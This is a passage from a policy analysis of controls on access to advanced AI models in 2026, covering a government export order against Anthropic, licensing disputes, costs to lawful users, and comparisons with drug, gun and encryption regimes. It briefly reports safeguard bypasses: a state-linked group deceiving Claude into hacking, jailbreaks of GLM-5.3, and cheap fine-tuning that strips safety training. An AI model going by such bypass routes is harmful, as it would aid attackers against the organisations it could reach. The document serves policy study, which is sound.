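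The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, except open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still export the weights of covered models without an individual licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

The framework also covered computing power. It gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment and imposed near-total restrictions on embargoed countries (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and some allies among them objected.

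The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The rule's effect on who could obtain weights was therefore never tested.

### The government intervenes in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most capable models for up to 30 days before their release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Events soon made it less clear how voluntary the system was:

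- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing members.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.
- **26 June:** The department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.
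- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Export rules depend on both nationality and location. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that a company may need no licence to send information to a Canadian in Canada but may need one for a South African in the United States. Users can disguise their location, and even an accurate location does not reveal citizenship. An exporter of machine tools knows its customer before the goods leave, but the provider of a hosted model may have millions of users who expect answers within seconds.

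#### The legal basis

The order was a letter to one company. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, it relied on both a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considered it new both to treat a model itself as a controlled item and to treat access to a model over a network as an export. The 1990s encryption rules applied when a copy of a program went abroad, whereas a foreign user of Fable receives only the model's answers.

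In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no code or technology. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for applying export rules to every foreigner in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

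#### The dispute over the reasons

The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. The company tested several weaker models, including one from China, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company who now works for an AI security firm, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those that other public models already pose. He also said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had a factual basis.

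In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two possible grounds for restricting a model. A government can act because the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or because it has a sensitive capability, even if that capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic's defence addresses only the first ground. A supporter of the second would say that a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

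That argument is usually weaker for a hosted model than for published weights, since the provider can shut the service down. It is stronger if an adversary can train a copy on the model's answers. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it this way. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said that the government had never raised the matter with it.

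#### GPT-5.6 and the claim of licensing

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the Trump administration's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's threshold for serious cyber risk, but that uncertainty justified a gradual release. It said this kind of government approval should not become normal. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for wide release.

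The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the voluntary framework had become compulsory in practice. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate after seeing what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The center warns that officials working under secret criteria could favour friendly companies, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It does not allege that either has happened.

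Critics and the companies disagree more about how the government should use such power than about whether it should have it. The center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process. By August members of Congress had introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that address some of these issues.

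The administration reportedly completed its testing framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details, according to the Center for American Progress. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot check which test results lead to a delay, or whether officials treat companies alike.

### Costs to lawful users

Biologists were among the clearest losers. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic promoted its scientific abilities but sent most biology questions to an older model, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August Anthropic loosened the safeguards for health and educational questions but said that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company's defence is that building more precise safeguards would have delayed the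 model for everyone else by weeks or months.

Restrictions have also blocked legitimate work by programmers and security teams. After the dispute in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Preventing misuse thus inconvenienced programmers who were only fixing bugs, as the rules on pseudoephedrine inconvenience people with colds.

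Verification can be quick for those who qualify. One security researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), reported being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. One successful applicant's account is weak evidence of how long others wait or how many give up. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

The June order caused the most abrupt loss of access. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and some businesses that had built it into their work had to stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The French president said European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

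Foreign organisations still had less access than US ones after the order ended. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only some US organisations could use it, while the company worked with the government to give access to more organisations in the US and abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country without such models may struggle to defend itself against attackers who have them. They add that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings.

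The access rules can exclude small firms. A new testing company may not have been registered for the year that Anthropic's easier route requires, and a start-up whose customers would give Mythos instructions directly cannot apply at all. An established competitor with accreditation and a compliance department can meet the conditions more easily, then use the model to improve its products. Axios calls the two AI companies cybersecurity's "kingmakers" for this reason. Unlike a drug distributor, which earns nothing on an order it refuses, an AI company can still sell a refused applicant the public version of its model. But, as Axios notes, it also makes money by selling selective access to capabilities it considers too dangerous for the public.

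Anthropic has tried to offset some of this exclusion. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The credits pay for use of Claude, so they do more to lower the price of access for these groups than to reduce the work of qualifying for it.

### Published data on refusals and misuse

The companies have published more about improvements in their safeguards than about how many people they affect. Anthropic reported in August that it had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its testing. In September it described the improvement as 85 percent fewer interventions on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Fewer mistaken interventions would be a clear gain, but a fall in all switches could include dangerous requests that now get through.

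Anthropic also reported about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for people using its coding tool. Part of that fall came from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the classifiers had become at recognising harmless work. Neither percentage shows how many requests Anthropic still blocks each day.

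Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of their security programmes do not include the numbers of applicants, approvals or refusals. Anthropic's target times would be more useful if it also published actual waiting times, particularly for Red Team applicants. When OpenAI announced the release of GPT-5.6, it did not name the roughly 20 customers who received it first.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The group had convinced the model that it was doing defensive security testing, the kind of claim that verification programmes are supposed to check. A case like this shows that misuse happens, but estimating the share that verification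 prevents would require figures for attempts by vetted users, unvetted users and people who switched to another model.

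## Whether the evidence carries over to AI models

Both supporters and opponents of restricting AI models appeal to older access regimes. The supporters' argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some access regimes reduced harm at an acceptable cost.
2. They did so because certain conditions held, such as a small number of suppliers.
3. Restricted AI models meet those conditions.
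4. Restricting AI models would therefore reduce harm at an acceptable cost too.

Opponents can build an argument of the same form on encryption:

1. Export controls failed to keep strong encryption from people abroad who really wanted it, and left many lawful users with weak protection.
2. They failed because encryption is information. Anyone could copy it, and foreign programmers could write their own.
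3. AI models are also information, and foreign companies make comparable ones.
4. Restricting AI models would therefore fail too.

The two conclusions conflict only if they are about the same kind of AI model. One can be correct for hosted models and the other for open-weight models, because people get access to them in such different ways.

### What the successful controls had in common

The evidence is clear enough in several cases to accept that some controls reduced harm. When the US government acted against suppliers of diverted precursors in 1995, amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved for a time. Methaqualone almost disappeared. Overdose deaths grew more slowly for two decades in states that had used triplicate prescription forms, and handgun permit requirements probably reduced killings in some states. It is less certain whether the burden on lawful users was acceptable, because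 researchers rarely measured it.

It is harder to explain why these controls worked. Comparing them with the failures suggests four conditions, each of which improves at least one term in the net benefit equation from the start of this reference:

- **Few suppliers** make it easier to block misuse, which raises b. Officials can watch a few chemical plants much more closely than thousands of pharmacies.
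- **No ready substitute** for misusers keeps displacement, d, low. People who had misused OxyContin could turn to heroin.
- **A good that is used up or traceable** keeps b from shrinking over time. A methamphetamine cook needs more pseudoephedrine for every batch, and a serial number can link a gun to its first sale.
- **Narrow lawful demand** keeps compliance and exclusion costs, C and E, low. Few patients needed methaqualone, but tens of millions of people get colds.

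A control burdens lawful users less when they have a good substitute. Doctors gave up barbiturates easily once they had Valium, but after the restrictions on pseudoephedrine, many people with colds had only phenylephrine, which doesn't work.

These conditions come from a few regimes whose results were already known, so they are closer to a hypothesis than a tested rule. Some successes don't fit them. Handgun permits, for example, seem to have saved lives even though handguns have many sellers and millions of lawful buyers. The condition about substitutes has the best support, because gains usually shrank or vanished when misusers could easily get an alternative.

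| Good | Few suppliers? | No ready substitute for misusers? | Used up or traceable? | Narrow lawful demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug precursors | Yes for factories, no for shops | Rarely for long | Used up | Yes for bulk chemicals, no for cold medicine |
| Controlled medicines | Few makers, many prescribers and pharmacies | No for opioids, yes for methaqualone | Used up, and traceable as far as the pharmacy | No for opioids, yes for methaqualone |
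| Firearms | No | Partly: theft, private sales, kits | Durable but usually traceable | No, except for types such as machine guns |
| Encryption | No, by the late 1990s | No | Neither | No |
| Hosted AI models | Yes, for the strongest models | Only for some months | Provider can log every use | No overall, yes for some tasks |
| Open-weight AI models | Only until release | No, once comparable weights are public | Neither | No |

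A hosted model meets more of these conditions than encryption did. An open-weight model meets hardly any of them once its developer publishes it, so the argument from encryption applies much more strongly to open-weight models.

### Copying, monitoring and withdrawal

A diverted drum of a chemical can make only so much of a drug, but a model's weights can be copied any number of times, as happened with PGP. Running the copies still takes hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, that many parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, would fill about 1.5 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. But an attacker can rent hardware, or pay a company that already runs the model.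 In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about $85 with closed models of similar ability.

Developers can try to build protection into the weights before release. Users can train away refusals, so Moonshot instead removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training material and kept general coding skills. As with the reformulation of OxyContin, misusers can switch to another product. Moonshot may also have removed less than it intended. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) mentions early test results suggesting that K3.1 Pro might be better at attacking software than GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

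The closest older parallel to a hosted model may be a methadone clinic where staff watch patients take each dose, because the model's provider handles every request. The provider can also withdraw the whole model. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic switched off two models for all users, whereas Australia took about a year to buy back its newly banned guns. But withdrawal doesn't undo what users have already done. If a model has written an attack program, people can still copy that program.

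Being able to monitor a model is only useful if the provider acts on what it sees. The DEA had records of billions of opioid pills and made little use of them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but independent evidence also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. When Ament and colleagues, from the research organisation Epoch AI, had GLM-5.3 develop attacks on web browsers, they did not trigger any provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own.

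Hosted models are also vulnerable when providers let customers train their own version of a model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment that used ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, to undo the safety training of an OpenAI model through the company's own service. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more basic vulnerability in place. However, a provider can inspect a customer's training examples, test the resulting model and delete it, while the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights.

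### The range of lawful uses

Few people had a lawful use for methaqualone by the time Congress banned it. By contrast, AI is useful in virtually every sector, including finance and health care, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) acknowledges even though it favours strict controls. Withholding a whole model from the public would therefore prevent far more lawful use than any of the older controls did.

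The earlier test of when a refusal is worthwhile also applies to AI models. Suppose, to invent some figures, that each misuser would do $1 million of harm and displacement is 50 percent:

| What the provider refuses | Loss to each lawful user | Break-even share of misusers | Actual share | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | $100 | About 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Requests to write attack code | $5,000 | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | Yes |

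*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

The narrower refusal is worthwhile even though it burdens each lawful user fifty times as much, because misusers make up a much larger share of the people it affects. Providers of hosted models can refuse some tasks and allow others, though they find this harder in biology than in computer security. A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to consider all the uses together.

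### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

Publicly available substitutes for the strongest American models come mainly from Chinese companies that publish their weights. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

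- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 known flaws in software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.
- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders.

The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

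| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Attacks that could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completions of The Last Ones | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two most reliable |

*Results from UK AISI and CAISI and Shen.*

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the American models, but it may still have been more useful to some criminals because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence.

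An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the one complete success in ten attempts than about the average result. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. A real company might also notice the failed attempts.

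A simpler way to compare open-weight and closed models is to measure how many months earlier a closed model first reached the same level. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the newest estimate, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI has also measured the gap in general ability.

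| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Strongest models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

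The organisations used different tests, so Barry's figure is not good evidence that the gap is widening again. AISI also warns against applying its results to other abilities. None of these estimates indicates how soon an open-weight model will match the biology skills that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict.

The gap in months can also hide a large difference in what the models can do. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 did so once about three months later. By December the best closed models could do much more than that test required. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a much better protected simulated network in every completed run.

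The supply of substitutes also depends on Chinese policy. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, ChinaTechNews reports. The strongest open-weight substitutes could become scarcer if the final rules cover general-purpose models with these abilities, but companies could probably keep publishing models such as GLM-5.3 if the rules cover only specialised tools.

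### What a head start is worth

The price of methamphetamine returned to normal within four months of the 1995 crackdown, so a gap of four to seven months is not unusually short for an access control. A restriction that works until a substitute arrives prevents roughly

**m × b × g**

where m is the monthly harm from misuse if everyone had the model, b is the share that the restriction blocks, and g is the gap in months. If m were $100 million and b 60 percent, a six-month gap would prevent $360 million of harm and a four-month gap $240 million. After that, the restriction brings little further benefit unless some misusers fail to switch, but lawful users keep paying for it, as they did with the rules on cold medicine.

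Defenders can also use the gap to make later attacks harder. Fasano and colleagues report that members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available. This is a substantial benefit, though the figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities were fixed, and defenders would have found some of them without Mythos.

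Publishing a fix for a flaw can also help attackers for a short time, because it reveals where the flaw was before the update has reached all users. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working attacks on six successive versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 in computing costs each. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

The value of a delay also depends on how much harm widespread access would do. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Lambert expected more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. By early autumn, GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month, and there was little public evidence of new harm.

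A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely kept to the earlier view but admitted to being nervous about it, and took back the word "fine" as a description of what was coming. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm. Losses from attacks before and after August would be a better measure, but closed models were improving over the same months, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of GLM-5.3.

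### Chips as precursors

Hendrycks and colleagues make the most explicit case for treating AI like older dangerous goods. They compare advanced AI chips to fissile material and the precursors of chemical weapons, and propose that governments track the chips and stop smuggling. They want developers to guard model weights as other organisations guard sensitive information. They also want AI companies to detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

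Advanced chips resemble chemical precursors in several respects. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, officials can count them because they are physical objects, and the buyers of large quantities are mostly data centres. Controlling chips is therefore more like regulating chemical wholesalers than checking customers at a pharmacy, and wholesale controls had the better record.

But a drug maker uses up precursors with every batch, whereas a chip can train one model after another for years. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run it without the chips that trained it. Gomes also points to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite severe export restrictions on chips. The company claimed that R1 rivalled leading closed models. This is evidence that chip controls did not stop Chinese developers, but the controls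 may have slowed them. A chip shortage could explain part of the gap of several months, though measurements of the gap cannot separate that from other causes.

Chip smuggling is another form of displacement. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That was well under 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which exceeded $70 billion over roughly the same period. Other networks may have gone undetected.

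Fissile material and chemical weapons are also weak precedents for showing that controls work, because attacks with them are so rare that researchers can hardly measure the effect of any rule. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better argument, which is that the possible harm is large enough that it could justify a control even if it blocked only a small share of misuse.

The comparison with DNA orders fits hosted models, since the company running the model sees each request before fulfilling it. Screening is easier for DNA, however, because a supplier can check an order against the sequences of known pathogens. No similar list exists for requests to an AI model, and the same request may come from a criminal or from a company testing its own network.

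### June 2026 and the encryption controls

The June 2026 order against Anthropic resembles the encryption controls in several ways. The Commerce Department again used export law to restrict software, treated people differently by nationality, and acted even though foreign models could reportedly do some of the same work. American companies again warned that their customers would go elsewhere.

The parallel with encryption is weaker in how the controls could fail. Anybody with a copy of PGP could send it abroad, but customers of a hosted model have no copy to send. One skilled programmer could also write a strong encryption program, while training a leading AI model takes a large company and a great deal of computing power. Foreign competitors can still catch up, as Brokat did in encryption, but so far they have needed months to match each advance.

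The order lasted less than three weeks, too short a time to measure lost business, but it may have given foreign customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can take away. AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that a provider cannot change or discontinue a copy a user already holds. If lawful customers switch for that reason, restrictions on hosted models will increase demand for models without restrictions.

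### The argument that closing access weakens safety

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Few countries have the computing power to train leading models. The United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and China has about 15 percent. Users in other countries who lose access to open weights must depend on foreign providers or turn to informal channels, where nobody can watch for misuse.

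Some of Gomes's evidence concerns lawful users more than criminals. In a 2025 survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Most of these employees were presumably trying to do their jobs. The survey supports the claim that people get around restrictions on useful tools, but it does not show how many attackers do so or whether the tools they switch to are as good.

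Another argument is that restrictions deprive defenders of useful tools. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more.

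Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, thinks that claim is overstated. Hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week. Papadatos wants developers to keep dangerous capabilities out of open releases. The disagreement is partly about which defenders to consider. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can use a new model immediately, while a hospital may gain little from the same weights until somebody builds them into a product.

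Z.ai acted more cautiously than its argument suggests. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing a similar but much longer head start.

Gomes does not defend unrestricted release either. The paper accepts that combining restrictions with monitored, subsidised access would keep more users where somebody can audit them. Trusted access programmes and Anthropic's credits for open-source security offer something close to this. Gomes would prefer to let people download weights but build controls into the chips that run them, so that the hardware could verify what a model is doing and limit unapproved uses. Hendrycks and colleagues would also put an important control in the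 hardware. But the chips already in use lack these features, and attackers could keep running open-weight models on them for years.

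## Design choices for AI access rules

The chips now in use cannot limit what a model does, so for some years access rules will have to work through the companies that release models. A company can close a customer's account but cannot take back weights it has published, so hosted and open-weight models need different rules. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover hosted models in much more detail than open-weight ones.

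### The control point

Wholesale controls on drug precursors had a better record than rules at the pharmacy counter, which suggests restricting access where there are few suppliers. For a hosted model, that point is the provider's own service, where the provider can allow some tasks and refuse others. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of rule "differential access" when it aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers. IAPS, the think tank behind the paper, proposes making lower-risk capabilities available as widely as possible and giving certain defenders priority for riskier ones.

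In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access. Anyone could anonymously download small models for learning. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, with identity checks that tighten as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through a service that logs every use.

Access to an open-weight model can be controlled effectively only until its developer publishes the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a large open-weight model for less than $200. They therefore propose testing whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining, and not allowing developers to publish the weights of the most capable models at all.

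A national ban on publishing model weights binds only developers the government can reach. The White House's testing framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, AI principal at the firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The ban gains time only if a domestic developer would otherwise be the first to release weights with a given ability. If a Chinese company has already released such weights, the ban deprives lawful users of an alternative to its model and hardly affects attackers.

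### Thresholds and expiry dates

Under the 40-bit limit on encryption exports, companies knew in advance what they could sell, but the limit had no analytical basis and faster computers soon made it obsolete. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants AI rules to have the same clarity. Officials could publish what triggers a review and keep the tests secret. In June 2026 there was no published trigger. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

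Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) and the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), both start from the amount of computing used to train a model.

| Proposal | What it covers | When it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the largest developers | Emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days |
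| Anthropic | Developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations for a model, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | An agency reviews the criteria at least once a year |
| De Mooy | Models that meet a published computing or capability threshold, followed by tests of dangerous abilities | The developer may release the model if the review runs out of time |

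Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. De Mooy points out that a developer can stay just below a computing threshold, or add dangerous skills through later training that uses little computing power. Chemists who make "designer precursors" exploit drug laws in much the same way. Anthropic expects that developers may need less computing power to train a dangerous model as methods improve. If so, the thresholds would need to fall, but the summary of the Frontier Act mentions only a power to raise them.

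Toh and Jain would use computing power only as a first indicator. They would also consider a model's abilities, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicates. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also put a fairly weak model in the top tier if an airline used it in its operations.

Yearly reviews may be too slow. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, cites a UK government estimate that AI hacking ability doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between reviews.

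A restriction could also lapse when substitutes appear, as some members of Congress proposed for encryption exports in the 1990s. The Frontier Act has a partial equivalent, since a model's help with building a weapon counts as a danger under the bill only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". The government would struggle to justify renewing an emergency order on that ground once people could download a model that gave the same help.

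A single test result can make that comparison misleading. A better rule would name several tests in advance and require the government to show, at each renewal, that no open-weight model passes them. A ban on publishing weights could lapse in the same way once comparable foreign weights were available.

### Gatekeepers and their income

Opioid distributors were poor gatekeepers partly because refusing an order cost them money. AI companies also have a financial interest in who gets access, because they profit from selling it selectively.

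Several proposals would use outside evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Anthropic suggests letting a government agency block releases, with limits on its discretion. One option would allow the agency to act only on specific failings, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Another would require it to go to court. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the system to aircraft certification.

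Anthropic also suggests a way to keep developers from choosing lenient evaluators. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. The Frontier Act would instead have each of the largest developers hire its own licensed verifier. The verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, and the GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

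A verifier that relies on one developer for its fees has the same conflict of interest that the opioid distributors had. The GAO could expose that conflict, but assigning verifiers to developers at random and having developers fund them jointly would do more to prevent it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, though these two measures do not obviously favour it over its rivals.

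These evaluators would assess models and developers, but the company would still decide whether a particular biologist or security firm gets access. A rule could require the company to keep its vetting staff separate from its sales staff and to have an outsider check a random sample of vetting decisions.

A government gatekeeper has no sales to protect, but it may favour its political allies. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool, and prefers that companies voluntarily share models with the government before release. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. This weakens the case for an independent commission, which would once have been the obvious solution. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger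 Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the ruling made non-political regulation of AI much harder.

Ball proposes that politicians decide how safe a model must be and that private technical bodies, supervised by the government, determine whether it meets that standard. This would protect the technical findings from some political pressure, but the private bodies would still need income that did not depend on the companies they examined.

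With open weights, the developer can control access only at the initial download. Toh and Jain would let approved users download some mid-level models, but, as with PGP, one user can defeat the control by passing on a copy.

### The charge that gatekeeping protects large firms

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Ball goes further and considers restricted access to the strongest models incompatible with a democratic republic. De Mooy's narrower complaint is that officials had published no criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations with government-approved access to an advanced model in the summer of 2026, and that smaller firms and researchers had no standing to negotiate.

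Mowshowitz replies that some restriction on the strongest models is inevitable. If attackers and defenders get a model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their systems. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

The charge is therefore strongest against lasting restrictions. An approved firm that can use a better model six months before its competitors gains an advantage over them, and that advantage grows if each new model starts another six months of restricted access. Anthropic's and the Frontier Act's revenue thresholds exempt small developers from safety duties but don't help small firms that want to use the models.

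Under American gun law, some permits go to everyone who meets fixed criteria. A rule could likewise require an AI company to give access to every applicant who meets published conditions. This would help small firms only if they could afford to meet the conditions.

In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) suggests public funding for open-source models whose biases and origins people can examine. That would reduce dependence on a few companies, but if those models were as good at hacking as the restricted ones, attackers could use them too.

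### Refusals and appeals

Gun buyers in the United States who are refused a purchase can appeal to the FBI. Two proposals for AI rules would give developers similar rights. Under the Frontier Act, a developer could seek a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an order, and could then go to court. De Mooy's proposal would give developers written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. Neither proposal would give an appeal to users whom a developer refuses, such as a biologist turned down by Anthropic.

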